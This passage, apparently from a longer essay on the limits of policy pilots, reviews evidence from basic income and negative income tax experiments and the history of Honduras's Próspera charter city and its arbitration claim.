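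Different causes call for different pilots, and each kind of pilot has its own blind spot.

| Cause of the change at scale | Example | Pilot that could reveal it | What it might still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for a limited number of jobs | Job-search help in France | Different shares treated in different areas | Employers' slow reactions |
| Higher local demand and wages | Cash in Kenya, public works in India | Whole districts treated together | Taxes and national prices |
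| Scarcer staff | Class sizes in California | Staff hired from the whole range of applicants | How many people would train for the job later |
| A different operator | Teachers in Kenya, migration in Bangladesh | Some sites run by the eventual operator | Opposition that only a large programme provokes |
| Selective publication | Nudges | Large trials with every result published | Changes in the programme itself as it grows |

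*The Economics of Scale-Up* (Davis, Guryan and colleagues, 2017) shows how a small pilot can measure how quickly results decline as the quality of staff falls. An organiser who needs twenty tutors would normally hire the best twenty applicants. The organiser can instead rank several hundred applicants and hire some from further down the list, but some of the first pupils will then get a worse tutor than they could have had.

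List proposes a more general remedy in *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024). Researchers usually test an idea under favourable conditions against no programme. He wants them to also test a version that faces, from the start, the constraints it would meet at scale, such as ordinary staff, a normal budget and imperfect compliance. If the favourable version works and the constrained one fails, the idea may be sound but the country is not yet able to carry it out. For the invented town, this might mean having an ordinary council office run the scheme in some towns while the designers' engineers run it in others.

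Politics is harder to include in a pilot. A union has little reason to fight over a few contract teachers in a charity's trial, but good reason to fight when the government plans to hire thousands. The Kenyan study included union opposition only because the national reform was already under way around its 192 schools. The town's hospital staff might tolerate a 25-hour week for three years, but doctors' and nurses' unions would negotiate over every clause of a national version, so the country might adopt rules that no town had tried.

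## Negative income tax and basic income experiments

The invented town's scheme gives every adult an equal share of a common fund. People usually ask first whether recipients of such payments will stop working. Governments and charities have run trials on this question since 1968. The evidence is now fairly good for small groups over a few years, but much weaker for a whole country.

A *basic income* is a regular payment to everybody, without conditions. A *negative income tax* pays only people with low earnings, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. It has a *guarantee*, which is what a person with no earnings receives, and a tax rate, which is the share of each extra dollar of earnings that comes off the payment. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a tax rate of 50%, someone who earns $10,000 receives

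12,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = $7,000.

The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000. A country that gave everybody $12,000 and paid for it with a 50% tax on all earnings would leave this person with the same $17,000 in total. But most basic income trials hand out the money without collecting a tax to fund it. The final incomes below ignore existing taxes and benefits.

| Earnings | Negative income tax | Basic income with a 50% tax | Basic income in a typical trial |
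|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $52,000 |

A negative income tax can reduce work in two ways. The payment gives people more money, so they can afford to work less, which economists call the *income effect*. The payment also falls as earnings rise, so an extra hour of work brings in less, which they call the *substitution effect*. A typical basic income trial produces only the income effect, so it cannot show how much people would work if they also faced a higher tax on their earnings.

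### The four American experiments

The United States ran four experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1982. The economist Gary Burtless surveyed their results in *The Work Response*.

| Place | Years | Families | Guarantee (% of poverty line) | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50 to 125 | 30% to 70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | 50 to 100 | 30% to 70% |
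| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77 and 101 | 40% and 60% |
| Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | 92 to 135 | 50% and 70% |

Some Seattle and Denver families had a tax rate that started at 70% or 80% and fell as their income rose. The New Jersey experiment enrolled poor two-parent families in declining cities. All the families in Gary were black, and single mothers headed most of them. Seattle and Denver enrolled a broader mix of families, including some with higher incomes.

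Across the four experiments, husbands worked about 7% fewer hours than husbands in the control groups, while wives and single mothers each worked about 17% fewer. The husbands' reduction came to 119 hours a year, or roughly three weeks of full-time work. In Gary, Seattle and Denver, people who kept their jobs cut their weekly hours only slightly. Most of the reduction came from people who spent longer between jobs.

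These reductions made the payments an expensive way to raise incomes. Two-parent families in Seattle and Denver received about $2,700 a year more in payments than control families received in ordinary benefits, but earned almost $1,800 less. Taxpayers would therefore have spent about $3 to raise such a family's income by $1.

Burtless also shows that simply comparing two plans could easily mislead. To save money, the organisers put a larger share of the poorest families on the least generous plans and of better-off families on the most generous ones. In one year, husbands on a low guarantee in Seattle and Denver earned $962 less than expected, and husbands on the highest guarantee only $592 less, as if more generous payments discouraged work less. When Burtless compared the two plans for men with the same mix of earlier incomes, the low guarantee appeared to raise earnings by $753 and the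 high one to cut them by $1,994. Neither figure is precise, because few men at each income level were on each plan.

Families also had a reason to hide their earnings, since every dollar they reported reduced their payment. Researchers checked the survey answers from Gary, Seattle and Denver against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. In Gary, the employers' reports showed no fall in earnings and a much smaller fall in employment than the surveys had. In Seattle and Denver, they showed almost no fall in wives' earnings, but the falls for husbands and single mothers were only a little smaller than in the surveys.

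Burtless argues that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost earnings. The economist Orley Ashenfelter replies that a real programme would use government records to calculate payments, so this cost might be small. Burtless points out that those records can arrive up to 18 months late, too late for a monthly payment. Ashenfelter wanted a new experiment that tested for misreporting from the start. It is still unknown how much of the 17% figure for wives reflects misreporting.

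### How a time limit changes the response

A three-year trial can understate how much people would cut their work under a permanent policy, because they may need time to change jobs or reorganise their households. A temporary payment also adds less to a family's wealth than a permanent one would. If a family receives $1,000 a year for three years and spreads the money over thirty years, it can spend about $100 more each year, while a permanent payment would let it spend $1,000 more.

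But a temporary negative income tax can also exaggerate the response. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour and faces a 50% tax rate for three years. An hour off costs her $5 during the trial and $10 afterwards, so if she has been meaning to take a few months off, she will do it now. Burtless compares this to a sale on leisure. If the tax rate were permanent, an hour off would always cost $5 and she would have no reason to hurry.

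The Seattle and Denver organisers could compare shorter and longer trials because they had promised some families three years of payments and others five. Husbands on the five-year plans cut their working hours by up to 13%, about twice the second-year reduction among husbands on the three-year plans. The largest cuts were 27% for wives and 32% for single mothers. According to one analysis, husbands needed 2.4 years to make 90% of their full adjustment in working hours, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years, so a three-year trial would have ended before most of the women had finished adjusting.

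How long people expected the program to last also affected how much they worked. After two years, when both groups had had the same time to adjust, husbands and wives promised five years had cut their work more than those promised three. People on three-year plans, especially women, reacted more strongly to the tax rate itself, which is evidence that they took more time off while it temporarily cost them less in lost pay.

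Which error is larger depends on the policy. A short trial probably understates the response to a high guarantee with a low tax rate, but it could understate or overstate the response to a low guarantee with a high tax rate. Burtless estimates that the results understate the long-run effect of a modest negative income tax by no more than a third.

### Marriage, and a town in Manitoba

In the late 1970s, sociologists working on the Seattle and Denver experiment reported that black and white couples who received the payments separated about 50 percent more often than control couples. Richard Nathan, in *Lessons for Future Public Policy and Research*, writes that this finding helped weaken the case for a negative income tax under President Carter. Nathan had helped develop an earlier plan like this for President Nixon, but later decided the plan was a mistake.

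Oddly, the least generous plans seemed to break up the most marriages. The sociologists suggested that even a small guarantee made wives more independent, while a large one also relieved the money troubles that strain a marriage. In 1990, twelve years after politicians had needed an answer, Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker analysed the data again. They objected that the original analysis had mixed the payments with job counselling and training, and had included childless couples. When they looked at the payments alone among couples with children, they found no clear effect. Members of the original team defended their result, and the two sides never agreed.

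Canada ran an experiment called Mincome from 1974 to 1979. In Dauphin, Manitoba, a town of about 10,000 people, every household could claim a guaranteed income if its income fell low enough. The governments that paid for Mincome lost interest before anyone had analysed most of the data. Decades later, the health economist Evelyn Forget compared Dauphin residents with similar people elsewhere in the province. She found that hospital stays among Dauphin residents had fallen by 8.5% relative to the comparison group, and that more teenagers had stayed on for the last year of high school. Only a minority of families drew payments at any one time, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing the money was available, or from the influence of classmates and neighbours.

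Dauphin also offers rare evidence about norms. In *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labour market participation in Dauphin fell by about 11 percentage points. They compared the town with Winnipeg, where Mincome's recipients were scattered across a large city, and attributed nearly a third of the fall to living in a community where everyone could claim. Perhaps people find it easier to leave a bad job when their neighbours might do the same. But Dauphin was a single farming town, and its residents differed from Winnipeg's in many other ways.

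### Finland and Kenya

The Finnish government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month during 2017 and 2018, and they kept the money if they found work. It chose them at random and made participation compulsory, which avoided the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. The payment was close to the basic unemployment benefit, so it hardly made people richer but mainly let them keep more of what they earned, which is nearly the reverse of the typical trial in the table above. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group. But the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit, which affected the control group more, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the basic income. Recipients also reported greater satisfaction with life, although only 31% of them and 20% of the control group answered the survey.

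A much longer experiment is under way in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in the chosen villages. It covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*. Some villages receive about $22.50 a month per adult for twelve years, and others received the same amount for two years. A third set received the value of the two-year payments as a lump sum. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then all three groups had received about the same amount, but only people in the twelve-year villages expected the payments to continue.

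In the twelve-year villages, local businesses' profits (not counting the family's own labour as a cost) had risen by about half, and there were 25% more businesses outside farming. People did less paid farm work and more work in their own businesses, so their total hours did not change. The lump sum had similar or larger effects on business. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects, even though recipients had received as much money. A lump sum can buy a shop's first stock at once, and a villager with ten more years of payments ahead can save up for the stock and still eat if the shop fails, but two years of small payments are not very good for either purpose.

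A longer promise of payments reduced work further in Seattle and Denver, but in Kenya it encouraged people to start businesses. The Kenyan recipients were far poorer and had few chances to borrow, which probably explains the difference. A short trial would have underestimated how much the longer policy reduced work in Seattle and Denver and how much it encouraged new businesses in Kenya.

Because whole villages took part, Banerjee and colleagues could also study local markets. Farm and construction wages rose, and workers from outside the villages seem to have filled the jobs that residents left. Consumer prices showed no clear change, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The paper discloses that two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

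### The OpenResearch trial

The largest American trials give large payments, but only to a small number of scattered people. OpenResearch, a research non-profit with funding from Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran the most thorough of these from November 2020 to October 2023. Altman had argued in 2016 that new technology might make a basic income necessary and that somebody should try it on a small scale first.

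The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in the Dallas and Chicago areas or in nearby counties. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 controls received $50 a month. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%. Most participants had answered a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, and everyone received $50 a month for a time before the lottery so that people likely to drop out could do so first. In the final round of main interviews, 96% responded.

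Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues revised the estimates in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) in January 2026. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than that of controls, and recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working. The first version, in July 2024, had put these differences at about $1,500 and 2 points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. For each dollar of payment, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

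Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and could rule out even small improvements, although some supporters of basic income hope that it will let people hold out for better jobs. College attendance did not clearly rise either. Recipients felt better during the first year, but their wellbeing then returned to the level of the control group, a decline that a one-year trial would have missed.

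The estimates also depend on who reports the work. Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and by 6.6 points in employers' reports to state agencies, and the 4.1-point estimate combines the two sources. In Gary, the estimated effect was smaller in official records than in families' own reports. Families there could gain by hiding work, whereas OpenResearch recipients received $1,000 regardless of what they reported. The state records miss some freelance and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

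The difference in employment grew during the second year, then narrowed as the payments neared their end. Recipients looked harder for work in the final year, presumably because they would soon need the money. The three-year average therefore combines a period when recipients were still adjusting to the payments with one when they were preparing to lose them, and neither reflects how people would behave with a permanent income. But recipients spent nearly all of each payment as it came instead of spreading it over later years. If people treat temporary money this way, a short trial may understate the response to a permanent income by less than the usual theory implies.

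*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had no effect on broad measures of household stability, and so did not reproduce the marital findings from Seattle and Denver. This does not settle the old dispute, because the trial paid individuals a fixed sum, while a negative income tax depends on the whole family's income. Other members of recipients' households were more likely to enter education or training, although recipients themselves showed no clear increase in college attendance.

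### What 122 American pilots add up to

The OpenResearch study was one of at least 122 guaranteed income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted $481 million in payments to more than 40,000 people. Only 35 of the pilots were randomised and had published results for individuals, and 30 of those reported employment results.

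Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 pilots, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. Those four (OpenResearch, Chelsea in Massachusetts, and Los Angeles and Compton in California) included 55% of the recipients in all 30 pilots.

The simple average counts a pilot with 100 recipients as much as the one in Los Angeles, which had 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients turns the rise of 0.8 points into a fall of about 0.4. Small pilots also produce very noisy estimates, and half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. With 151 recipients, 175 controls and about half of each group in work, the standard error is roughly 5.5 points even if nobody drops out. If the payments really cut employment by 3 points, the estimates from such pilots would usually fall between a drop of 14 points and a rise of 8. The actual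 results ranged from a fall of 19 to a rise of 20.

Not all of the large pilots are good. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its original sample, while the OpenResearch pilot kept nearly everyone. The average pilot lost 37%. If recipients who found work were more willing than other recipients to answer the final survey, the payments would seem to have helped people into jobs even if they had not. The OpenResearch pilot is the best single guide to how a few years of payments affect work in the United States, and its result is close to economists' earlier estimates from other sources of unearned income.

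Corinth and Mayhew advise caution about even the best pilots. All of them ran during or soon after the pandemic, when the government was also sending money to most households or inflation was unusually high. They add that it is unclear whether the results would carry over to an economy that AI had already transformed, which is when some supporters expect a basic income to be needed.

### What the trials leave out

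A national basic income of $1,000 a month for 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Donors or distant taxpayers funded nearly all the trials, so no recipient paid noticeably higher taxes because of them.

Trials with scattered recipients also leave out general-equilibrium effects. If millions of people worked less, employers might raise wages, which would draw some people back to work and help those who never left. A small trial could therefore overstate the final fall in hours worked. Effects on prices are just as hard to judge. The Kenyan villages and the earlier Kenyan study by Egger and colleagues show some local effects, but landlords in a large city might respond differently if every tenant had another $1,000 a month.

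A national guarantee could also change norms about work. Nathan asks whether people would see it as government approval of more leisure. A trial with a few hundred scattered recipients cannot test this, because their friends and employers still expect people to work. Results from Dauphin suggest that the effect may be real, but even there, people lived in a country that otherwise kept its old expectations about work.

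People will also plan around a permanent income only if they believe it will last. In 2018 a new government in Ontario cancelled a three-year trial after about a year. A voter who remembers that may keep her job under a supposedly permanent scheme, while a daughter who grew up with the scheme may trust it enough to leave hers. Even the twelve-year Kenyan payments don't last long enough to show what happens when children grow up expecting an income for life and choose their schooling accordingly.

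In *A Critical Analysis of Basic Income Experiments* (2018), Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who supports basic income, builds a wider criticism on these gaps. The public wants to know whether a national policy would work, but researchers measure only a small part of the answer, which journalists and politicians then treat as the whole. Better statistics would not solve this, because people disagree about what counts as success. Someone who thinks every healthy adult should have a job will see a 7% fall in hours worked as a failure, while someone who wants workers to be able to refuse bad jobs may see the same fall as the policy's purpose. Widerquist would keep the trials, but he wants researchers to start from the questions people are arguing about and explain how far each result helps to answer them.

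The American experiments support his complaint. In 1970, while the Senate was debating Nixon's plan, officials released early figures from New Jersey that showed no fall in work. Government auditors called the report premature, and later results showed that people did work less. Nathan thinks the experiments first promoted the idea of a negative income tax and then, under Carter, helped to destroy it. He would run such trials only if politicians want to deal with a problem, do not know how, and are willing to consider the policy being tested. He says the country was never ready to pay for a negative income tax, whatever the experiments found.

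### Using trials to build a model of a country

Economists can reply that a trial can measure how people respond to money and tax rates without reproducing a whole country, and that a model can then combine those responses with national population data. The American experiments were useful for this. Burtless found that their estimates of how working hours respond to pay and income varied much less than estimates from ordinary survey data.

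A model can also estimate effects that a trial doesn't measure. Burtless reports simulations of an income guarantee at the poverty line for American families. About 43% of families would receive payments with a 50% tax rate, but only about 20% with a 70% rate. In one simulation, couples who received payments cut their working hours by 10% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. Among all couples in the country, hours fell by 3.5% at the lower rate but only 1.5% at the higher one, because far fewer couples received payments at that rate. A trial that enrolled only recipients would have made the lower rate look better for work.

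Two simulations based on results from Seattle and Denver disagreed about how a negative income tax would affect single mothers' work. For a guarantee at 75% of the poverty line with a 50% tax rate, one predicted that they would work 2.4% less and the other 9% more. The simulations differed mainly in their assumptions about how generous existing welfare benefits were, and further trials of a negative income tax would not have corrected those assumptions.

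Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, model the longer-term effects of giving every American adult the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a higher tax on labour. People in the model work, save, have children and pay for their children's education. Daruich and Fernández checked the model against evidence that included how lottery winners change their work and how extra family income affects children's development.

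In the main version, the reform leaves people who are adults at the time as badly off as if they had kept the old system and consumed 6% less. For later generations, this loss eventually reaches 22%. People work less straight away, and they save less, so businesses gradually have less capital. The higher tax also reduces what parents invest in their children's skills. National output ends up almost 20% lower.

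The verdict changes when Daruich and Fernández change one part of the model at a time.

| Version | Adults at the time of the reform | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tax, with skills and capital free to change | Lose 6% | Lose 22% |
| Children's skills unaffected by the policy | Lose about as much | Lose about half as much |
| Capital and interest rate fixed | Gain | Lose less still |
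| Consumption tax instead of labour tax | Gain on average | Gain on average |

With the consumption tax, people gain on average instead of losing, although some still lose. Daruich and Fernández attribute the gains to replacing labour taxes with consumption taxes, not to the basic income. They mention two other models in which later generations benefit from a basic income of similar size. Both models used consumption taxes, and neither let parents invest in their children.

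No trial so far could distinguish between these versions. A trial that gives parents money without raising their taxes can show whether they spend some of it on their children, but not whether they would invest less in skills if a higher tax made those skills less rewarding. The size of the trial also matters because, in the model, the losses are much greater when everyone receives the payment than when a single generation does, even if wages and interest rates stay fixed. An ordinary trial is closer to the single-generation case.

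Revising a model can also change what a government would conclude about the same policy, without any new trial. In a 2020 version of their paper, Daruich and Fernández found that a basic income made older people better off at the expense of the young and future generations. By 2022, their main result was that people who were already adults would also lose on average. In their 2024 article, they still report large losses and still attribute them mostly to what they call endogenous dynamic linkages, chiefly parents' investment in their children.

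## Charter cities and other zones with their own rules

A *charter city* is a new city with its own laws on nearly everything, on land that a state sets aside for it. It changes far more than an income experiment, which alters one payment and leaves a country's courts, employers and tax offices as they were. The American economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 as a way for poor countries to adopt better rules without first persuading everybody to accept them.

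### Romer's proposal

Romer (2010) argues in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* that poor countries copy technologies readily but are much slower to copy rules, such as land titles or tradable fishing quotas, even when the benefits are well known. He partly blames the usual ways of changing rules. A vote or decree changes them for the whole country at once, so leaders have to persuade or coerce everyone who prefers the old rules.

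In his alternative, a government chooses a nearly empty piece of land, big enough for perhaps ten million people, and writes a charter that sets out the city's rules. It then finds someone investors trust to uphold those rules, because people who pay for roads and power stations need decades to recover their money, and some governments cannot credibly promise to keep the rules for that long. Finally, anyone who likes the rules may move in.

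Romer offers two models for the third step. In one, a city manager with strong powers answers to the country's elected leaders, much as the head of a central bank does. In the other, a foreign government becomes a partner, as Britain was in Hong Kong, but by invitation. In his 2009 talk *Why the world needs charter cities*, he imagined a coalition of nations in this role. The Center for Global Development, which published his essay, hoped the new cities would give millions of very poor people their first formal jobs, many of them in clothing factories and call centres.

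The best argument for charter cities is that they don't impose new rules on people who want to keep the old ones. Romer discusses Stockholm, which held a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter the city centre at busy times. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but 52% then voted to keep it. Nearly half the voters were still left with a charge they had rejected. If a new city charged drivers from its first day, everyone who moved there would know about the charge before they came. Romer expects that some of them would have voted against the same charge at home.

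But he mainly wants countries to copy rules that already work elsewhere. Free entry protects people much less when nobody has lived under the rules before. A family considering a city with Hong Kong's rules can find out what life in Hong Kong is like, but if the city used the invented town's work scheme, the family would have only the AI system's forecast.

### What Shenzhen's success proves

Romer's main example is Shenzhen, which China made a special economic zone in 1980. It lies next to Hong Kong and adopted similar market rules. Romer says it grew from a thinly populated area to a city of about 15 million, and that such zones helped spread good rules to the rest of China.

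Shenzhen's location next to Hong Kong also helped. China opened three other zones at about the same time, in Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, under broadly similar rules, and none of them grew like Shenzhen. But location alone can't explain the growth, because the area had stayed poor for the previous three decades despite being next to Hong Kong. The rules and the location probably each made the other more valuable. Hong Kong's manufacturers needed cheap land and labour nearby, and the new rules allowed them to use them in Shenzhen. A country that copied the rules on a remote coast might therefore gain very little.

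Shenzhen also had money from abroad, young migrants from all over China and a national government that badly wanted it to succeed. Some of its growth must have come at the expense of other places, much as the French job-search scheme helped some graduates at the expense of others.

Economists have tried to separate these effects by comparing zones with similar places. In a 2013 article on China's special economic zones, Jin Wang compared municipalities that received a zone early with those that received one later. The zones attracted more foreign investment, and not merely by drawing firms away from other places. Wages rose more than the local cost of living. But the later zones brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more. The early municipalities may have had better prospects anyway, since the Chinese government tends to start its experiments in favoured places.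 Outside China, Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) used satellite images of night-time light to track zones in 22 emerging economies. They found that growth was hard to sustain and that larger zones, and those near large markets, tended to do better.

Shenzhen shows that a government can allow very different rules in one place and that the place can then grow very fast, but it is unclear from this example how much of that growth another place could expect from the same rules.

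### How Honduras created Próspera

Honduras came closest to carrying out Romer's plan. He advised on its first attempt before withdrawing in 2012. According to PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, a critical history on an Italian campaigning website, opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges, and the Supreme Court struck down the first law in October 2012. In December, Congress removed four of the judges. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow a new kind of zone, the ZEDE (the Spanish initials of "zone for employment and economic development"), and it passed a detailed law later that year.

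Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first ZEDE to open. A company formed in 2017 by American and other investors drew up the plan, and a committee appointed by the Honduran executive approved the charter in 2018. The zone later expanded to land near La Ceiba, on the mainland.

It departed from Romer's plan, which called for an empty coast and a foreign government to guarantee the rules. The land on Roatán lies beside the village of Crawfish Rock, where people protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. Instead of a foreign government's guarantee, investors relied on contracts and on trade and investment treaties. The treaties let foreign companies bring claims against Honduras before international arbitrators, but a Honduran cleaner who works there can't bring such a claim under them. Romer's foreign partner would have upheld the rules for everyone in the city.

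Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* describes the company as the zone's developer, organiser and operator. Private arbitrators settle most disputes about contracts and property unless the parties choose another method. Libre Mercado's *Honduras, contra las cuerdas por violar la promesa de autonomía* (2025), a sympathetic account from Spain, lists tax rates of 1% on company profits, 5% on personal income, 2.5% on sales and nothing on income from capital. Firms can choose among several regulatory frameworks. The company planned to earn money by developing land and charging residents for what it calls "governance-as-a-service".

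Under this business model, the organisation that runs the trial also sells the arrangement, so it has good reason to report success. This makes the trial weaker evidence about how well the rules work. According to *Próspera*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, the promoters present the zone as a platform that other jurisdictions could adopt, and want to expand it worldwide.

### Disputed jobs and disputed sovereignty

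Published job figures vary widely. Libre Mercado reports 950 active jobs, about 276 companies and more than 1,700 residents from over 40 countries. Erick Brimen, the company's chief executive, told La Prensa, a Honduran newspaper, that some 600 companies had created about 3,500 jobs at the zone's peak (*El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*). The counts may refer to different dates or include different kinds of work. Próspera also offers electronic residency to people who live abroad, so it may have more residents than people living in the zone.

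The *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), Honduras Próspera Inc.'s main written case in the arbitration, says that 40% of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone and that the company has given the village running water, English classes and transport to school. The law required 90% of the zone's workers to be Honduran. The memorial quotes several grateful workers, but the company collected their testimonials itself. Even an accurate count of jobs would not measure the zone's effect, because the island has a busy tourist trade and some people would have found other work there.

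Fernando García Rodríguez, whom the Castro government appointed to oppose the zones, told la diaria that Próspera is trying to become a state within a state. He calls it a political experiment to test whether people can do without the state. He also objects that researchers there do medical work without proper certification. Próspera advertises itself as an unusually flexible place for health and biotechnology firms and relies on insurance to make them follow its rules.

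The company replies that thousands of special zones exist around the world and that creating one is an exercise of sovereignty. It also claims that opposition to the zones never had popular support, citing a 2022 poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters gave that opposition as a main reason for their vote. The poll is weak evidence, since a voter can strongly oppose the zones and still care more about prices or crime.

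### The repeal, the ruling and the claim

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022, Congress repealed the 2013 law and began to remove the zones from the constitution, but never completed the removal.

The old law promised investors a transition of at least ten years if it was repealed, or longer if they had a separate stability agreement. Honduras had also signed a treaty that guaranteed the rules to Kuwaiti investors for 50 years. The company argues that this guarantee extends to Americans through a *most-favoured-nation* clause, which obliges a state to treat one country's investors as well as any other's. If the company is right, one government bound its successors for about twelve four-year presidential terms.

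The company took its claim to the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, in December 2022 without first challenging the repeal in the Honduran courts, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. It claimed about $10.7 billion, which ZNetwork's *Corporate Dominance of International Trade System Is Ending*, an article opposing such claims, put at around a third of the country's yearly output. Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but the cases already under way continued. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*.

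In September 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously declared the zones unconstitutional and ruled eight to seven that they had been void from the beginning (El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*). The company says that Castro's allies had packed the court and that earlier judges had upheld the zones at least three times. Its opponents make a similar complaint about the removal of the four judges in 2012.

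The company has since reduced its claim. In October 2025 it asked the tribunal either to restore its rights and compensate it for losses so far, or to award it $1.63 billion. Newspapers have often repeated the older figure, as El Mostrador's *Próspera* did in June 2026.

| Amount | What it measures, according to the company |
|---|---|
| $166 million | Money it had raised |
| $63.7 million | What its businesses are worth now, at most |
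| $1.69 billion | What they would have been worth without the government's actions |
| $1.63 billion | The difference, which it now claims as damages |
| $10.6 billion | The "intrinsic value" of its business plan, had it been able to carry it out |

To assess damages, the tribunal must decide how a city that barely existed would have fared under rules that no longer apply. An evaluation of the trial would also need a counterfactual. The experts the company hired give two values for the lost project, one more than six times the other, which suggests that the zone's short life showed little about how it would have developed. The Honduran constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos accepts that investors have grounds for a case because they invested while the law was in force. He told La Prensa that they must still prove their losses, and that nobody has expropriated their property.

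The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (19 March 2026), it refused to hold a separate hearing on Honduras's objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction. One objection is that Próspera's founders did not establish the zone lawfully. The arbitrators will consider this with the main case because they thought it too closely connected with the rest of the dispute.

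On 21 September 2026, the Honduran attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. The next day the company said it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026)). The talks would first establish which rules now apply to its investment, then seek a friendly settlement that preserves it. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, said he would listen but had to enforce the Supreme Court's ruling.

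Nine days after the complaint, a different ICSID tribunal dismissed another company's $460 million claim against Honduras, ruling that it had no power to hear the case. Aspra called it Honduras's first win among 13 cases, according to Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026). The result is weak evidence about Próspera's chances, but it shows that a large claim can end in no payment.

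### What it costs to stop a trial

A trial is valuable partly because a country can abandon an arrangement that turns out badly. Suppose a government thinks a zone has a 40% chance of bringing the country $1 billion and a 60% chance of costing it $1 billion if it continues. If the government can learn which is true at little cost and stop a bad zone for nothing, the trial is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = $0.4 billion.

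If stopping costs $1.63 billion, the government will do better to keep even the bad zone, and the trial is worth

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −$0.2 billion.

The guarantee to investors has made the trial a bad bet, even though the zone and the odds are the same with or without it. Próspera covers only a few square kilometres, but closing it could cost Honduras a noticeable share of its yearly output, whereas Popper assumed that a government could reverse a small reform cheaply.

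Investors reasonably want a guarantee that a zone's rules will last. They won't build a port that the next government can make worthless, and without ports and offices there is nothing to test. Romer wanted an outside guarantor for this reason. But a firmer promise to keep the rules leaves the country less able to change them in response to what it learns.

A government could reduce the conflict by deciding before anyone invests what will happen if the trial fails. It could promise to repay investors' audited spending with interest, but not the profits they had hoped to make. In Próspera's case, repaying everything the company had raised would cost about a tenth of what it now claims. The contract could also set dates on which the country may withdraw and name the results that would justify withdrawal. Investors would want higher returns in exchange, and some would stay away. The invented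 town would face the same question if a software company built the register and the fund in reliance on a long contract.

La Prensa reports that the companies in Próspera, Honduras, still operate, but without the legal framework that attracted them. The zone's supporters can blame any poor results on the government's hostility, and its opponents can attribute any success to favours that ordinary towns don't receive.

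### If every place had the zone's rules

Promoters of such zones want many more. In *The Network State* (2022), the American investor Balaji Srinivasan, who backed Próspera, proposes that online communities buy land in several countries and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. He opened a school for the movement in Malaysia in 2024, but it operates under Malaysian law. In the United States, Donald Trump proposed in 2023 building as many as ten "freedom cities" on federal land, and supporters have since lobbied for zones with lighter regulation. Neither proposal has produced a self-governing city that researchers could compare with its neighbours. In August 2026, la diaria reported that Próspera was advertising further zones, including a project in Africa.

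All of them would depend on attracting people and firms from places with other rules, which makes their results hard to extend to a world where every place had adopted the same ones. Imagine ten equal regions. Each has 100 firms that make a profit of 10 apiece and pay 25% of it in tax, so each region collects 250. One region cuts its rate to 5%, and half the firms in each of the other nine move there. It now has 550 firms and collects

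550 × 10 × 5% = 275.

One of ten regions cuts its tax rate by four fifths and still collects more revenue than before, while the other nine collect only 125 each. If they all copy the lower rate, firms have no reason to prefer one region to another. Each region then has 100 firms again and collects 50, a fifth of what it collected at the start.

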